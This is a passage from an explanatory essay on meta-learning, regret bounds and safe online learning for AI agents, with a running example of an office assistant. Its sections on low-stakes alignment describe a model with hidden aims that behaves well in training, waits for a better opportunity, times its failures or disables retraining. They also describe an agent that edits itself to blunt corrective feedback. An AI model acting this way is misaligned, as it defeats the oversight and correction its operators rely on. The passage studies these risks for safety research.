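With G = D = 1, 100 rounds per task and δ = 0.05, R̄/m is at most 0.14 even without any transfer. The second term is 0.15 after 1,000 tasks but 1.41 after 12, which exceeds the largest possible loss. The ARUBA paper reduces this term by a factor of order √m under slightly different conditions. If the regret bound for each task stays below √(2m), the reduced term is 0.20 after 12 tasks, so a year of monthly tasks could support a rough guarantee.

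The expectation is over new tasks as well as examples, so even with a good bound, the learner can do badly on an occasional task. More importantly, the new task must come from the same source as the old ones. A supplier that installs assistants in hundreds of similar offices could reasonably treat the next office as another draw, but the firm can't treat April's software as one, because the software from January, February and March was not a random sample from a collection that included April's.

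## Learning algorithms that were themselves learned

In methods such as ARUBA, from the previous section, people choose the learning algorithm, and experience adjusts only its starting point and step size. Training can also produce the whole algorithm. Suppose a supplier trains a network on records from thousands of offices. Each training sequence lists one office's requests in order, each followed by the correct response, and the network must predict each response from what came earlier in the sequence. Offices have different rules, so to predict well, the network must infer the current office's rules from the sequence so far. After training, it can infer a new office's rules in the same way, with its weights fixed.

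This is in-context learning, in which a model with fixed weights adapts to examples in its input. It is also a form of meta-learning. The outer loop is the ordinary training of the weights, and the inner loop is the network's computation as it reads a sequence. Large language models show the same ability after training on general text. Most of them are transformers, networks whose attention layers let each position in a text draw on all earlier positions.

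### Why training leads towards Bayesian prediction

Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, argue that such training approximates Bayesian prediction. Suppose each training sequence comes from a task θ, which occurs with probability p(θ). At step t the network reads the history x_{<t} and gives a probability q to each possible next observation. Its loss is −ln q for the observation that follows, measured in nats, so a prediction of 50% costs ln 2, or 0.69 nats. For a given history, the expected loss is

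H(p(· | x_{<t})) + KL(p(· | x_{<t}) ‖ q(· | x_{<t})),

where p(· | x_{<t}) is the prediction of someone who knows how common each task is but not which one is under way. The network has no influence on the first term, the entropy of p. The second term is zero only if q equals p, so the best possible network predicts

p(x_t | x_{<t}) = Σ_θ p(θ | x_{<t}) · p(x_t | θ).

This is the Bayesian prediction, which weights each task by its probability given the history. The network can make it without applying Bayes' rule explicitly, as long as its internal state preserves whatever in the history matters for later predictions, such as the numbers of heads and tails in a series of coin tosses.

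The exact Bayesian predictor gives any sequence at least p(θ) times the probability that task θ gives it, where p(θ) is the probability of task θ in training. Its total log loss therefore exceeds that of a predictor given θ from the start by at most ln(1/p(θ)). With 1,000 equally common tasks, this regret bound is 6.9 nats, however long the sequence. The bound is infinite for a task that never occurs in training.

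### A fair coin

Suppose that half the coins in the training set land heads with probability 0.2 and the other half with probability 0.8. If D is the number of heads minus the number of tails so far, the Bayesian predictor gives heads the probability

0.2 + 0.6 · 4^D / (1 + 4^D).

A lead of three heads is enough to raise this to 0.79.

When the predictor is given a fair coin, the difference D is rarely close to zero after many tosses, so the prediction is nearly always close to 0.2 or 0.8. Either prediction has an average log loss of −½ ln 0.2 − ½ ln 0.8 = 0.916 nats per toss, compared with 0.693 for a prediction of 50%. The excess loss approaches 0.223 nats per toss and does not shrink with more tosses, because the predictor started with zero probability on the coin being fair, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

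A simple counting rule avoids this. After h heads in n tosses, it assigns heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). On any sequence of n tosses, its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed prediction by at most ln(n + 1). The table shows the expected regret of both predictors on a fair coin, in nats, relative to always predicting 50%.

| Tosses | Trained on 0.2 and 0.8 | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|
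| 100 | 17 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 206 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 2,177 | 3.9 |

The counting rule is also a Bayesian predictor, for a training set in which every bias between 0 and 1 is equally common. The difference in regret therefore comes from the range of training tasks. A narrow range can lower regret on some coins. On a coin with bias 0.8, the specialised predictor has an expected regret of at most 0.69 nats, while the counting rule's is about 3 nats after 1,000 tosses.

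Adding a few fair coins to the training set might not help a real network. If one training coin in a million is fair, the exact Bayesian predictor has a regret of at most 13.8 nats on a fair coin. But ignoring fair coins would raise a network's average training loss by only about 0.0002 nats per 1,000-toss sequence, so training would do almost nothing to correct it.

### How close transformers come to the Bayesian predictor

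Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate the error that better training can remove from the error that it can't. They study tasks in which the model must predict a number from an input after seeing some examples. Each task belongs to one of T types, such as linear functions, and the examples within a task are independent. For squared error, they show that

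expected error = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

The Bayes gap is the mean squared difference between the model's predictions and the Bayesian predictor's. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains even for the Bayesian predictor, and only more examples in the context can reduce it.

They bound the Bayes gap for a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention. If the model trains on N sequences of p examples and computes m features of each example, the expected gap is at most of the order of

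m^(−2s/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of input features plus one, and s, at most 1, describes how smoothly the Bayesian predictor responds to changes in the examples. With the best choice of m, the first two terms together shrink as (pN)^(−2s/(d+2s)). For ten input features and s = 1, halving them takes about 90 times as much training data.

The posterior variance is at most the lowest worst-case error that any method could achieve on the true type of task, plus a penalty for not knowing the type. After k examples, the penalty is at most a constant times

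((1 − a)/a) · e^(−Dk/2) + (T − 1) · e^(−Ck),

where a is the true type's share of the training tasks, D is the minimum average evidence that each example provides against a wrong type, and C is another positive constant. A rare type is only a small handicap. If it makes up 1% of the training tasks, the factor (1 − a)/a is 99, and about 9/D extra examples cancel it.

Wakayama and Suzuki tested these predictions on a standard GPT-2-style transformer, using a mixture of linear and non-linear tasks for which they could compute the exact Bayesian predictions. A formula that combined N and p explained 91% of the variation in the Bayes gap, while formulas that used only one of them explained 3% or less. After a few examples, the transformer was almost as accurate as a Bayesian predictor that knew the type of task in advance.

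These results all concern new tasks drawn from the training distribution. A network with a Bayes gap of zero would still lose 0.22 nats per toss on the fair coin. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the gap changes little when the inputs shift slightly, but they assume that the distribution of tasks stays the same. Their result could apply if April's software presents invoices differently, but not if it introduces kinds of task absent from training.

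### Learning what the tasks share

In *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*, Magen and Vardi (2025) determine almost exactly how much a learned learner can gain from experience for one family of tasks. Each task has two classes of points, spread as spherical clouds around the centres μ and −μ in d dimensions. The centres vary from task to task but always lie at distance R from the origin and in the same unknown k-dimensional subspace.

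Their simplified transformer has a single trained matrix W. From M labelled examples (x_i, y_i), with labels of +1 or −1, it classifies a new point x by the sign of

((1/M) Σ y_i x_i)ᵀ W x.

The average in brackets estimates μ, and W can learn which directions matter. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the trained model needs about k/R⁴ examples of a new task to reach a small constant error. A learner without earlier tasks needs at least d/R⁴, and even one that knows the subspace exactly needs at least k/R⁴. With d = 10,000, k = 100 and R = 2, that is about 625 examples without earlier tasks and 6 with them.

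The training that achieves this may require a lot of data. Magen and Vardi show that k/S² tasks with 1/S² examples each are enough, where S = R/√d is the signal-to-noise ratio. If the training tasks also have R = 2, that means about 250,000 tasks with 2,500 examples each. Unusually, the proof covers what gradient descent finds, but it assumes that the model is linear in its trained weights and that the new task's centres lie in the old subspace.

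### Tasks outside the training range

The training loss directly constrains a network only on tasks like those in training. On other tasks, a network that imperfectly approximates the Bayesian predictor might do worse or better than the exact predictor. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) found cases where the network does much better.

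Their tasks were linear functions of ten inputs, each defined by a weight vector of length 1, so the set of all tasks is the surface of a sphere. They trained transformers only on tasks within an angle φ of a fixed "pole", with 50 examples per sequence, and tested them on tasks from the whole sphere. When φ was below about 120°, the models did well inside the training region and worse outside it. Above about 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks almost opposite the pole. Adding noise to the answers raised the threshold to about 135°.

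The exact Bayesian predictor can't do this, because it gives zero probability to every task outside the training region. At best it settles on the nearest task inside that region. If φ is 120° and the new task lies at 175°, the nearest one is 55° away and the squared error is about 0.85, hardly better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. The transformers generalised because they had failed to learn the Bayesian solution. Above the threshold, they behaved much like ordinary least squares, which makes no assumption about where the weights lie. Below it, specialised models beat least squares when there were few examples, the same advantage that the specialised coin predictor has on its own coins.

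The untrained region was fairly small, however, since a 120° cap covers 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions. Coverage alone doesn't explain the threshold, because it was about the same in three dimensions, where the cap covers 75%. The threshold also didn't depend on whether the model had two, three or ten layers. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 distinct tasks, and those trained on too few failed on new tasks even inside the training region.

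Other changes of task are harder. Goddard and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers largely failed when the kind of function changed, or when the new weight vectors were at right angles to all the training vectors. When the tasks were small non-linear networks, the threshold was about 60° or 135°, depending on how the experimenters sampled the weights. No theory yet predicts the threshold for a new family of tasks, so the supplier of an office assistant couldn't calculate whether it had trained the assistant on a wide enough range of offices.

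### The regret of language models

Language models learn from text that was not designed as a set of online learning tasks, so their regret has to be measured experimentally. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, tested GPT-4 and several other models of that period. In each round, the model assigned probabilities to two actions and then saw the loss of both. The researchers included all past losses in the prompt and told the model to use them, but did not mention regret.

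On random losses and on losses that followed a steady trend or a wave, regret usually grew more slowly than the number of rounds, and GPT-4 sometimes beat standard algorithms. In runs of 500 rounds, Park and colleagues gave GPT-4o only each action's total past loss, to reduce costs. They fitted regret to a power of the number of rounds, where an exponent below 1 means sublinear growth, though no finite run can prove that regret will stay sublinear. On the two kinds of random loss, the exponents were 0.85 and 0.86 for GPT-4o, and 0.60 and 0.64 for follow the regularised leader, a classical algorithm that favours the action with the lowest past loss but avoids extreme choices.

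GPT-4 also recognised a strictly alternating sequence and predicted it well, although such sequences defeat a learner that always follows the past winner. Two small changes were enough to make it fail:

- In the first, the better action still alternated, but the losses were noisy.
- In the second, the action that the model favoured always cost 10 and the other cost nothing.

In both cases, Park and colleagues could not rule out that regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The second case shows how overconfidence increases regret. The two actions' losses add up to 10 in every round, so the better fixed action loses at most 5 per round on average. If the model's favourite action has a loss of 10 in every round, a model that always puts 70% on its favourite loses 7 per round, a regret of at least 2. A model that favours the two actions in turn, with only 51% on its favourite, loses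 5.1 per round, a regret of 0.1.

Park and colleagues offer a Bayesian explanation for the successes. They assume that the training text records people choosing the best action for a hidden loss but shows only noisy versions of that loss. If the hidden losses and the noise are Gaussian, a model that fits this text perfectly chooses as if it had added random noise to each action's total loss and picked the lowest. This is follow the perturbed leader, an algorithm with low regret on every sequence. As with the counting rule, a broad enough training distribution happens to produce a Bayesian predictor with a worst-case guarantee. The account, when fitted to GPT-4's choices, predicted them well where regret was low but not in the two failures.

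They also trained small transformers to minimise regret directly. For one linear attention layer trained on random losses, they prove that, under certain symmetry conditions, every optimal solution is a form of follow the regularised leader. This result depends heavily on the architecture, which can express only simple functions of the past losses. For larger models, their theorem assumes that training finds the exact minimum of an objective that counts only the worst sequences. In experiments, the trained transformers matched follow the regularised leader in both cases where GPT-4 had failed.

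### Runs longer than those in training

A learner that rereads its whole history does more work each round than the last, and eventually the history no longer fits in its context. Anand, Cao and colleagues (*Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, 2026) instead let a transformer carry a fixed-size vector from round to round. They prove that two layers are enough to run the weighted majority algorithm, which takes a vote among several experts and increases an expert's weight each time it is right. The vector stores the logarithms of the weights, so each update is an addition. The construction is exact only in an idealised limit of attention. For real attention, they prove that errors can be made as small as desired over any fixed number of rounds, but the required settings may depend on that number.

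They then trained a small transformer on sequences of up to 200 rounds, with four experts who were each right between 30% and 90% of the time, and tested it for 1,000 rounds.

| Learner | Regret after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| Bayesian predictor | −27.9 |
| Transformer with a continuous vector | −21.1 |
| Weighted majority | 4.9 |
| Transformer with a single word token as memory | 146.1 |

Regret can be negative because a good learner combines the experts' advice and can do the opposite of what a bad expert advises. The vector contained a running total of each expert's mistakes, with no sign that the totals decayed over time. This helps explain why the learner still worked at five times its training length.

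The same memory would hurt performance if the experts' accuracies changed. Suppose one expert is right 90% of the time and another 50% for 800 rounds, and then their accuracies swap. Their total scores would be level again only after another 800 rounds. Anand and colleagues kept each expert's accuracy fixed within a sequence, so they showed generalisation to longer streams but did not test non-stationary ones.

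Written notes can serve the same purpose in a language model. In the same task, DeepSeek-V3 had much lower regret when it could write a short note after each round, and its notes recorded how often each expert had been right. Park and colleagues found that a summary can instead hurt. On a sequence that first alternated and then became constant, GPT-4 did much worse with total losses than with the full history. These results are compatible because totals contain everything a learner needs when the experts' accuracy is fixed, but they omit the order of events, which reveals an alternating pattern. A later section covers deployed agents that keep such notes.

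### Why the regret theorems don't carry over

The regret theorem for online gradient descent depends on an inequality about that algorithm's update rule. A supplier may well train a network with the same rule, but the rule then updates the network's weights, and each round is a training step. The losses aren't convex in those weights, and even if they were, the theorem would bound only how far the total training loss exceeds that of the best fixed network. The learner inside the network updates its internal state by some other rule, which nobody wrote down, and the inequality may not hold for that rule.

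A proof that a transformer can run a good algorithm doesn't show that training will find weights that run it. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity*, split a transformer's error on a new task into parts due to too few examples in the context, the limits of the network, too few training tasks and imperfect optimisation. Their guarantee requires the optimisation error to be small, and it applies only to average error on new tasks from the training distribution.

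A regret bound covers every sequence, while a low training loss is an average over the training distribution. If a network is trained on coins that land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, a typical series of 100 fair-coin tosses is tens of millions of times less likely in training than it is for a fair coin, so the training loss is almost no guide to how the network will respond to it. Training on 200 rounds also doesn't constrain what the network does in round 201.

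For prediction, the firm can recover a guarantee without understanding the network by running the learned predictor alongside the counting rule and averaging their probabilities. Each predictor's weight is proportional to the probability it has assigned to the outcomes so far. The combination gives every sequence at least half the probability that the better predictor gives it, so its total loss is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, higher than that predictor's. This bound holds however the learned predictor was trained. On 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the combination reduces the expected regret from 206 nats to at most 3.4.

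## When a regret bound makes an agent safe

A bound on total loss, like the one for the combined coin predictor, is most useful when the loss comes from many small mistakes. If each of the assistant's mistakes costs the firm a few dollars and the assistant learns from it, low regret is close to what the firm means by safety. Low regret may offer little protection if a single mistake can empty the firm's accounts.

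### The low-stakes argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, works out the favourable case in *Low Stakes Alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The argument that low regret is then enough has four premises:

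- The training signal reflects the harm that decisions do.
- No small set of decisions can do much harm.
- Retraining is faster than the build-up of harm.
- The learner attains low regret.

If all four are true, a change in the world does limited damage. The system handles the new inputs badly until retraining corrects it, and the total loss while it adapts is small. Nobody has to foresee the difficult decisions.

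To make this precise, let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and an aligned system, one that acts as its operators intend, makes every later decision. Let ρ be the most that one output can change U_t, and let k be the latency, the number of steps before new data can affect the system's decisions. Over T decisions, the goal is to come within the order of

ρk√T

of the utility that an aligned system would have achieved.

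The connection to regret comes from a sum in which most terms cancel. Let y_t be the system's output and y*_t the aligned system's. U_t(y_t) already assumes aligned decisions from the next step on, so it equals U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}). The total shortfall is therefore

Σ [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)],

which is the regret of an online learner whose loss at each step is the utility it gives up. For convex losses and a fixed comparator, the standard theorem for SGD gives the required bound. Christiano works through the case k = 1 and expects longer delays to be similar.

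Suppose the office assistant handles 50 requests between nightly updates and no decision can make a difference of more than $10. Ignoring constants, the regret bound is $50,000 after 10,000 requests, or $5 per request. After a million requests, it is 50 cents per request. But if the assistant can also transfer $1 million, ρ is $1 million and the total bound after a million requests is $50 billion.

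### Harm that the training signal misses

Christiano considers a good objective the hardest part of the problem. Nobody can calculate U_t exactly, because the best decision may depend on facts that people learn only years later. He therefore accepts the weaker goal of doing as well in expectation as an aligned system, given what people know at the time. Even this fails if the firm rewards the assistant for a fraudulent payment that nobody has noticed.

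Keeping each decision small doesn't solve this problem. Christiano imagines a world so full of safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. An AI system could still do enormous damage there if people didn't understand what the steps were leading to. Regret calculated from a flawed signal could stay low while this happened.

### Decisions that matter too much

Whether the second premise holds depends on what the system can do. The firm can make it more plausible by capping payments and requiring a person to approve any change to a supplier's bank details. Christiano doesn't claim that the premise is true in general, and notes that it rules out AI systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. He divides alignment roughly into the low-stakes problem and the handling of catastrophes, and starts with the low-stakes problem because it is easier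 to define.

The premise is especially doubtful for a model that has learned the wrong aims. Such a model might behave well during training and pursue its own aims once it can do so successfully. Evan Hubinger, who described this risk with colleagues in 2019, argues that learning online does not make such a model less likely. A system that learns online and acts at step t is in the same position as one that was trained on steps 1 to t − 1 and then deployed. The main difference is that ordinary training usually happens in isolation, where mistakes do less damage. Correcting the model afterwards does not help if the damage is permanent.

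One answer to Hubinger is that online learning can change a model's behaviour even if it doesn't change its aims, because a model that expects swift correction has a reason not to misbehave. Hubinger agrees but doubts that this is an advantage. Early misbehaviour that people can repair warns them about the model, while a deterred model may wait for a better opportunity to misbehave.

Another answer is to estimate the probability of a catastrophe instead of requiring a worst-case guarantee. Hubinger has made such estimates himself, but they assume the data come from one fixed source. The source changes when the model first encounters a situation in which misbehaving would benefit it.

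A regret bound can't settle this disagreement, because it limits the total loss but not when losses occur. If the loss at each step is at most 1, a regret bound of 100 over 10,000 steps allows 100 complete failures even if the comparator has zero loss. A model with the wrong aims could fail on the 100 steps where failure best serves those aims. The firm can tolerate those failures if the stakes really are low, but otherwise even one may be too many, particularly if it disables the retraining that the bound depends on.

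### Correction that comes late or doesn't last

The latency k has to include the time needed to notice a mistake. If the firm takes 90 days to discover a fraud, k is 4,500 requests instead of 50, and the bound is 90 times larger.

Agents can also repeat mistakes after being corrected. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested a method in which an agent repairs a mistake and stores the lesson. The test used 185 tasks that agents had previously got wrong, each presented three times. An ordinary agent solved 18 of them all three times, and an agent using the method solved 35. About a third of the mistakes that the method repaired had recurred by the third encounter. An agent that needs several corrections for each mistake accumulates more harm than the low-stakes argument assumes.

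### Low regret for neural networks

Christiano concedes that such a regret bound is hard to prove for neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. But he argues that weak optimisation should hurt aligned and unaligned models alike, so the relevant comparator is the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method already needs an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. Given that explanation, he thinks it is reasonable to expect low regret against the aligned model.

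His comparator also changes over time, because it is an aligned version of the system's current model. He expects similar methods to cover this case. However, the dynamic regret bounds described earlier get weaker as the comparator moves further, so a system whose abilities change quickly could have a much weaker guarantee.

Christiano says he would change his mind if experiments showed problems with online bounds. Loss of plasticity is evidence of this kind, though it counts mainly against unmodified gradient descent, because the remedies described earlier reduced it.

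*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) raises a different objection. Regret guarantees assume a specified update rule and class of models, but an agent that can edit itself could make its updates less sensitive to feedback. It could also treat each correction as a special case and leave its general behaviour unchanged. An assistant that rewrites its own notes and procedures can already do this to some extent.

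### Why a low average is not enough

When a mistake can be permanent, safety depends on the probability of getting through all the steps without a catastrophe. With a 1% risk of catastrophe per step, the chance of surviving 10,000 steps is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. With a risk of one in a million per step, it is about 99%. But if a supplier runs 1,000 such assistants, together they take ten million steps, and the chance that none causes a catastrophe is about 0.005%.

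Sublinear regret doesn't prevent this. Suppose a learner makes √T mistakes in T rounds, and each has a 1% chance of being catastrophic.

| Rounds | Mistakes | Mistakes per round | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.004% |

An agent's average regret can fall over time even as its survival becomes almost impossible. The agent is safe only if its total risk stays small over any number of rounds.

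If an agent can learn about actions only by trying them, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in every environment. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions. One gives a reward of 1 in every round for as long as the agent repeats it. The other sends the agent permanently to a trap, a state where the reward is always 0. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can only guess, and after a wrong guess it loses a reward of 1 in every later round. Every algorithm therefore has regret proportional to T in at least one of the two environments.

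Many regret theorems for reinforcement learning avoid the problem by assuming there are no traps or that the agent restarts after each episode. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for such settings eventually enter every trap they encounter. A safe agent needs another source of information, such as a person it can ask.

### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues build the risk of catastrophe into the objective. In each round, the agent sees an input x_t and chooses an action y_t. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The probability of surviving all T rounds is the product of the payoffs.

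Instead of choosing for itself, the agent can ask a mentor, such as a manager at the firm, who then shows it what to do. The mentor follows a fixed policy π^m. Regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus the agent's:

R_T = Π μ_t(x_t, π^m(x_t)) − Π μ_t(x_t, y_t), multiplied over t = 1, …, T.

The aim is for the expected value of this total to approach zero as the horizon T grows, while the agent asks in a shrinking share of rounds. The agent never sees its payoffs. This is realistic because a firm can see that today passed without a disaster, but not that there was a one-in-a-thousand chance of one.

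To learn from the mentor's answers, the agent must be able to apply them to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, which means that for some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Copying what the mentor did for a similar input therefore adds little risk. For example, if a manager approved a $200 invoice from a familiar supplier, approving one for $210 should be almost as safe. Some assumption like this is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's policy were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues prove impossible even for simple policy classes and smoothed inputs.

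### Why rare questions are not enough in general

An agent that rarely asks questions can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a perfect mentor and local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1, its maximum. This holds even if the inputs are independent draws from the interval between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them all in advance.

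The construction divides the interval into f equal sections and makes one of two actions right in each section, independently of the others, so asking about one section reveals nothing about the rest. The wrong action adds no risk at the edges of a section and a risk of L/2f in the middle, so the payoffs satisfy local generalisation.

With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns about no more than a tenth of the sections. It can only guess in the others, so it makes about 450,000 wrong choices, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

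The number of sections has to be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. If there were few sections, the agent could ask about all of them. With a million, each wrong choice would carry so little risk that even an agent that always chose wrong would have at least a 61% chance of survival.

### An algorithm for learnable mentors

The construction needs mentor policies of unlimited complexity. Plaut and colleagues therefore restrict the mentor's policy to a known class that is learnable in ordinary online learning, either because its Littlestone dimension is finite or because its VC dimension is finite and the inputs are smoothed. For two possible actions, their algorithm first replaces the class with a finite set of representative policies. It then uses Hedge, a method that gives each policy a weight and lowers it when the policy is wrong. In each round, the agent does the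 following:

1. With a small probability p, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer.
2. Otherwise it draws a policy at random, in proportion to the weights, and considers the action that policy recommends.
3. If the mentor took the same action on a recorded input within distance ε^(1/n), where n is the number of input dimensions, the agent takes it. If not, it asks the mentor and records the answer.

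The proof multiplies the number of rounds in which the agent departs from the mentor's policy by the risk each departure adds. Hedge keeps the number of departures to the order of Tε, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The distance check limits the added risk of each to Lε^(1/n), because the mentor took the same action on a nearby input. The mentor's survival probability exceeds the agent's by at most this product, which is of the order of LTε^(1+1/n).

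A smaller ε makes the agent safer but increases the number of questions. With ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)) and p = 1/√(εT), the results are, in order of magnitude,

regret: T^(−1/(2n+1)), questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

With one input dimension and a million rounds, ε is 0.0001. The agent makes about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of about 0.0001, for a total of 0.01. With more rounds, the number of mistakes grows, but the risk per mistake shrinks faster. The table gives the same calculation for more dimensions.

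| Input dimensions | Added risk of catastrophe | Rounds in which the agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so the actual bounds are weaker. The natural logarithm of a million alone is about 14. Describing an office request would normally take far more than ten numbers, and the rate worsens with dimension because covering a high-dimensional space with examples takes an enormous number of questions.

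The computation is also impractical, because Hedge has to keep a weight for every policy in the finite set. For a class of VC dimension d, that set can contain up to (41/ε)^d policies, which is about 10⁵⁶ when d = 10 and ε = 0.0001.

### Actions with lasting consequences

Like ordinary regret, this guarantee evaluates the comparator, here the mentor, on the inputs that the agent encountered, including any that the agent's mistakes made worse. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) remove this weakness in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Their agent moves through an unlimited number of states, is never reset and may reach states from which it can't return. They define regret as the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and each follows its own path.

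The proof has three steps. The first takes a learner that receives the right answer every round and instead lets it ask for the answer with probability k/T each round, where k is now the expected number of questions. If the original learner's regret over k rounds was R(k), the new learner's regret over T rounds is at most (T/k) · R(k). The second step adds the distance check, which keeps the total risk small when the learner makes few mistakes.

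The third step needs no change to the algorithm. The payoffs can represent the probability of avoiding a move to a worse state. The agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them, and the bound r on its risk holds for all such choices of payoffs at once. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent's total regret is at most (T + 1)r. Roughly, a move to a worse state can reduce the reward by up to 1 in each of T rounds, but the probability of such a move is at most r.

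Regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million rounds, that is about 3% of T with one dimension and 53% with ten. Both grow more slowly than T, so in principle an agent can match its mentor and become self-sufficient even when some mistakes are permanent. The result extends to more than two actions if the agent learns a separate yes-or-no rule for each.

### Bayesian agents that ask for help

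Earlier approaches judged safety using a probability distribution over possible worlds instead of a measure of distance. Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses about its environment and its advisor. It assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action. The agent samples a hypothesis and plans the best action under it. It takes that action only if the advisor might also take it under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise, it asks the advisor to act. Over time, the agent can do better than its advisor because it learns which of the advisor's safe actions is best.

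If H is the effective planning horizon, total regret is of order H^(3/4) and the number of questions is of order H^(1/4). For a horizon of 10,000 rounds, these are 1,000 and 10. These rates look far better than those for unlimited states, but the regret bound also contains a factor of about N^(3/2) for N hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses this factor is 1,000, and the regret bound is not useful until H exceeds about 10¹².

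Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an unlimited list of world-models. Their agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. It asks the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better or when every policy's worst-case expected reward is zero.

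Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For an event E that is not too complex to recognise, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true world-model and c depends on E. The proof uses an imaginary world that is identical to the real one until E happens and then gives zero reward for ever. As long as E has not happened, no evidence can count against this world relative to the real one. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always takes it into account and avoids causing E. Nobody has to describe E or even recognise it as dangerous.

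With w = 0.001 and c = 0.01, a 99% guarantee needs a β of 0.9999999. Such an agent also avoids harmless novelties, so a manager might have to make the first booking in April's new software. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking approaches zero, but they give no rate for either. Calculating the agent's beliefs is also intractable except for very simple sets of models.

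*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies similar caution to an agent that only imitates a person. The agent keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.7 to approving an invoice and 0.3 to rejecting it, while another gives 0.5 to each. The agent approves with probability 0.5, rejects with probability 0.3 and asks the person with the remaining 0.2. If an event would have been sufficiently unlikely with the person in charge, the paper's theorem limits its probability with the imitator in charge.

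In a simulation, the imitator recommended restaurants to three demanding clients of a travel agency. It considered about half a million possible models of the person it was imitating. It asked that person about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The true model was among those it considered, and each client's preferences stayed the same.

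In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen presents this method as a response to the problem of learned aims. A model with hidden aims can influence the imitator's action only as far as the other plausible models agree, and when they disagree, the imitator asks before it acts. This answers Hubinger's objection that correction may come too late. But the method needs an explicit list of models, and the true model must be on it. Ordinary neural network training meets neither requirement. Cohen also warns that models with hidden aims may be difficult to eliminate in practice. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) go further and dispute the argument about hidden aims, along with five others, as it applies to systems trained to imitate humans.

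### Learning without a mentor

An agent might instead encounter catastrophes where they do no harm. *Online Learning 2*, a forum post about an idea of Jessica Taylor's, gives the learner a practice phase in which disasters are simulated or people assess its choices. Random practice would take far too long if disasters are very rare, so the learner samples situations from a guess about where the danger lies. If the guess underestimates the relative frequency of no dangerous situation by more than a factor of a, the amount of practice depends on a instead of on how rare disasters are. According to the post, a good enough guess may be very hard to find, and the method fails if the system can escape from the simulation.

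An agent can also do nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can follow an existing policy or abstain for a reward of zero. The reward for following the policy is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent knows that the policy works on one familiar input and that its reward changes gradually with distance from that input.

An agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. If every input is at distance T from the familiar one, even a cautious agent can't achieve sublinear regret, because trying once might add LT − 1 to its regret and never trying might add 1 every round. When inputs are drawn independently from a fixed source, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm achieves sublinear regret by acting only within a trusted region, and only where its evidence doesn't show that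 acting is harmful. Its regret bound gets exponentially worse with the number of dimensions.

The method also needs a safe way to do nothing. Holding back a suspicious invoice does little harm, but ignoring a fraud alert could do a lot. *AgentAbstain* (2026) introduces a benchmark for the separate, practical question of whether current agents recognise when to stop. It argues that earlier tests each covered only part of the problem, such as refusing harmful instructions or asking for clarification before starting.

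### An agent that runs for years

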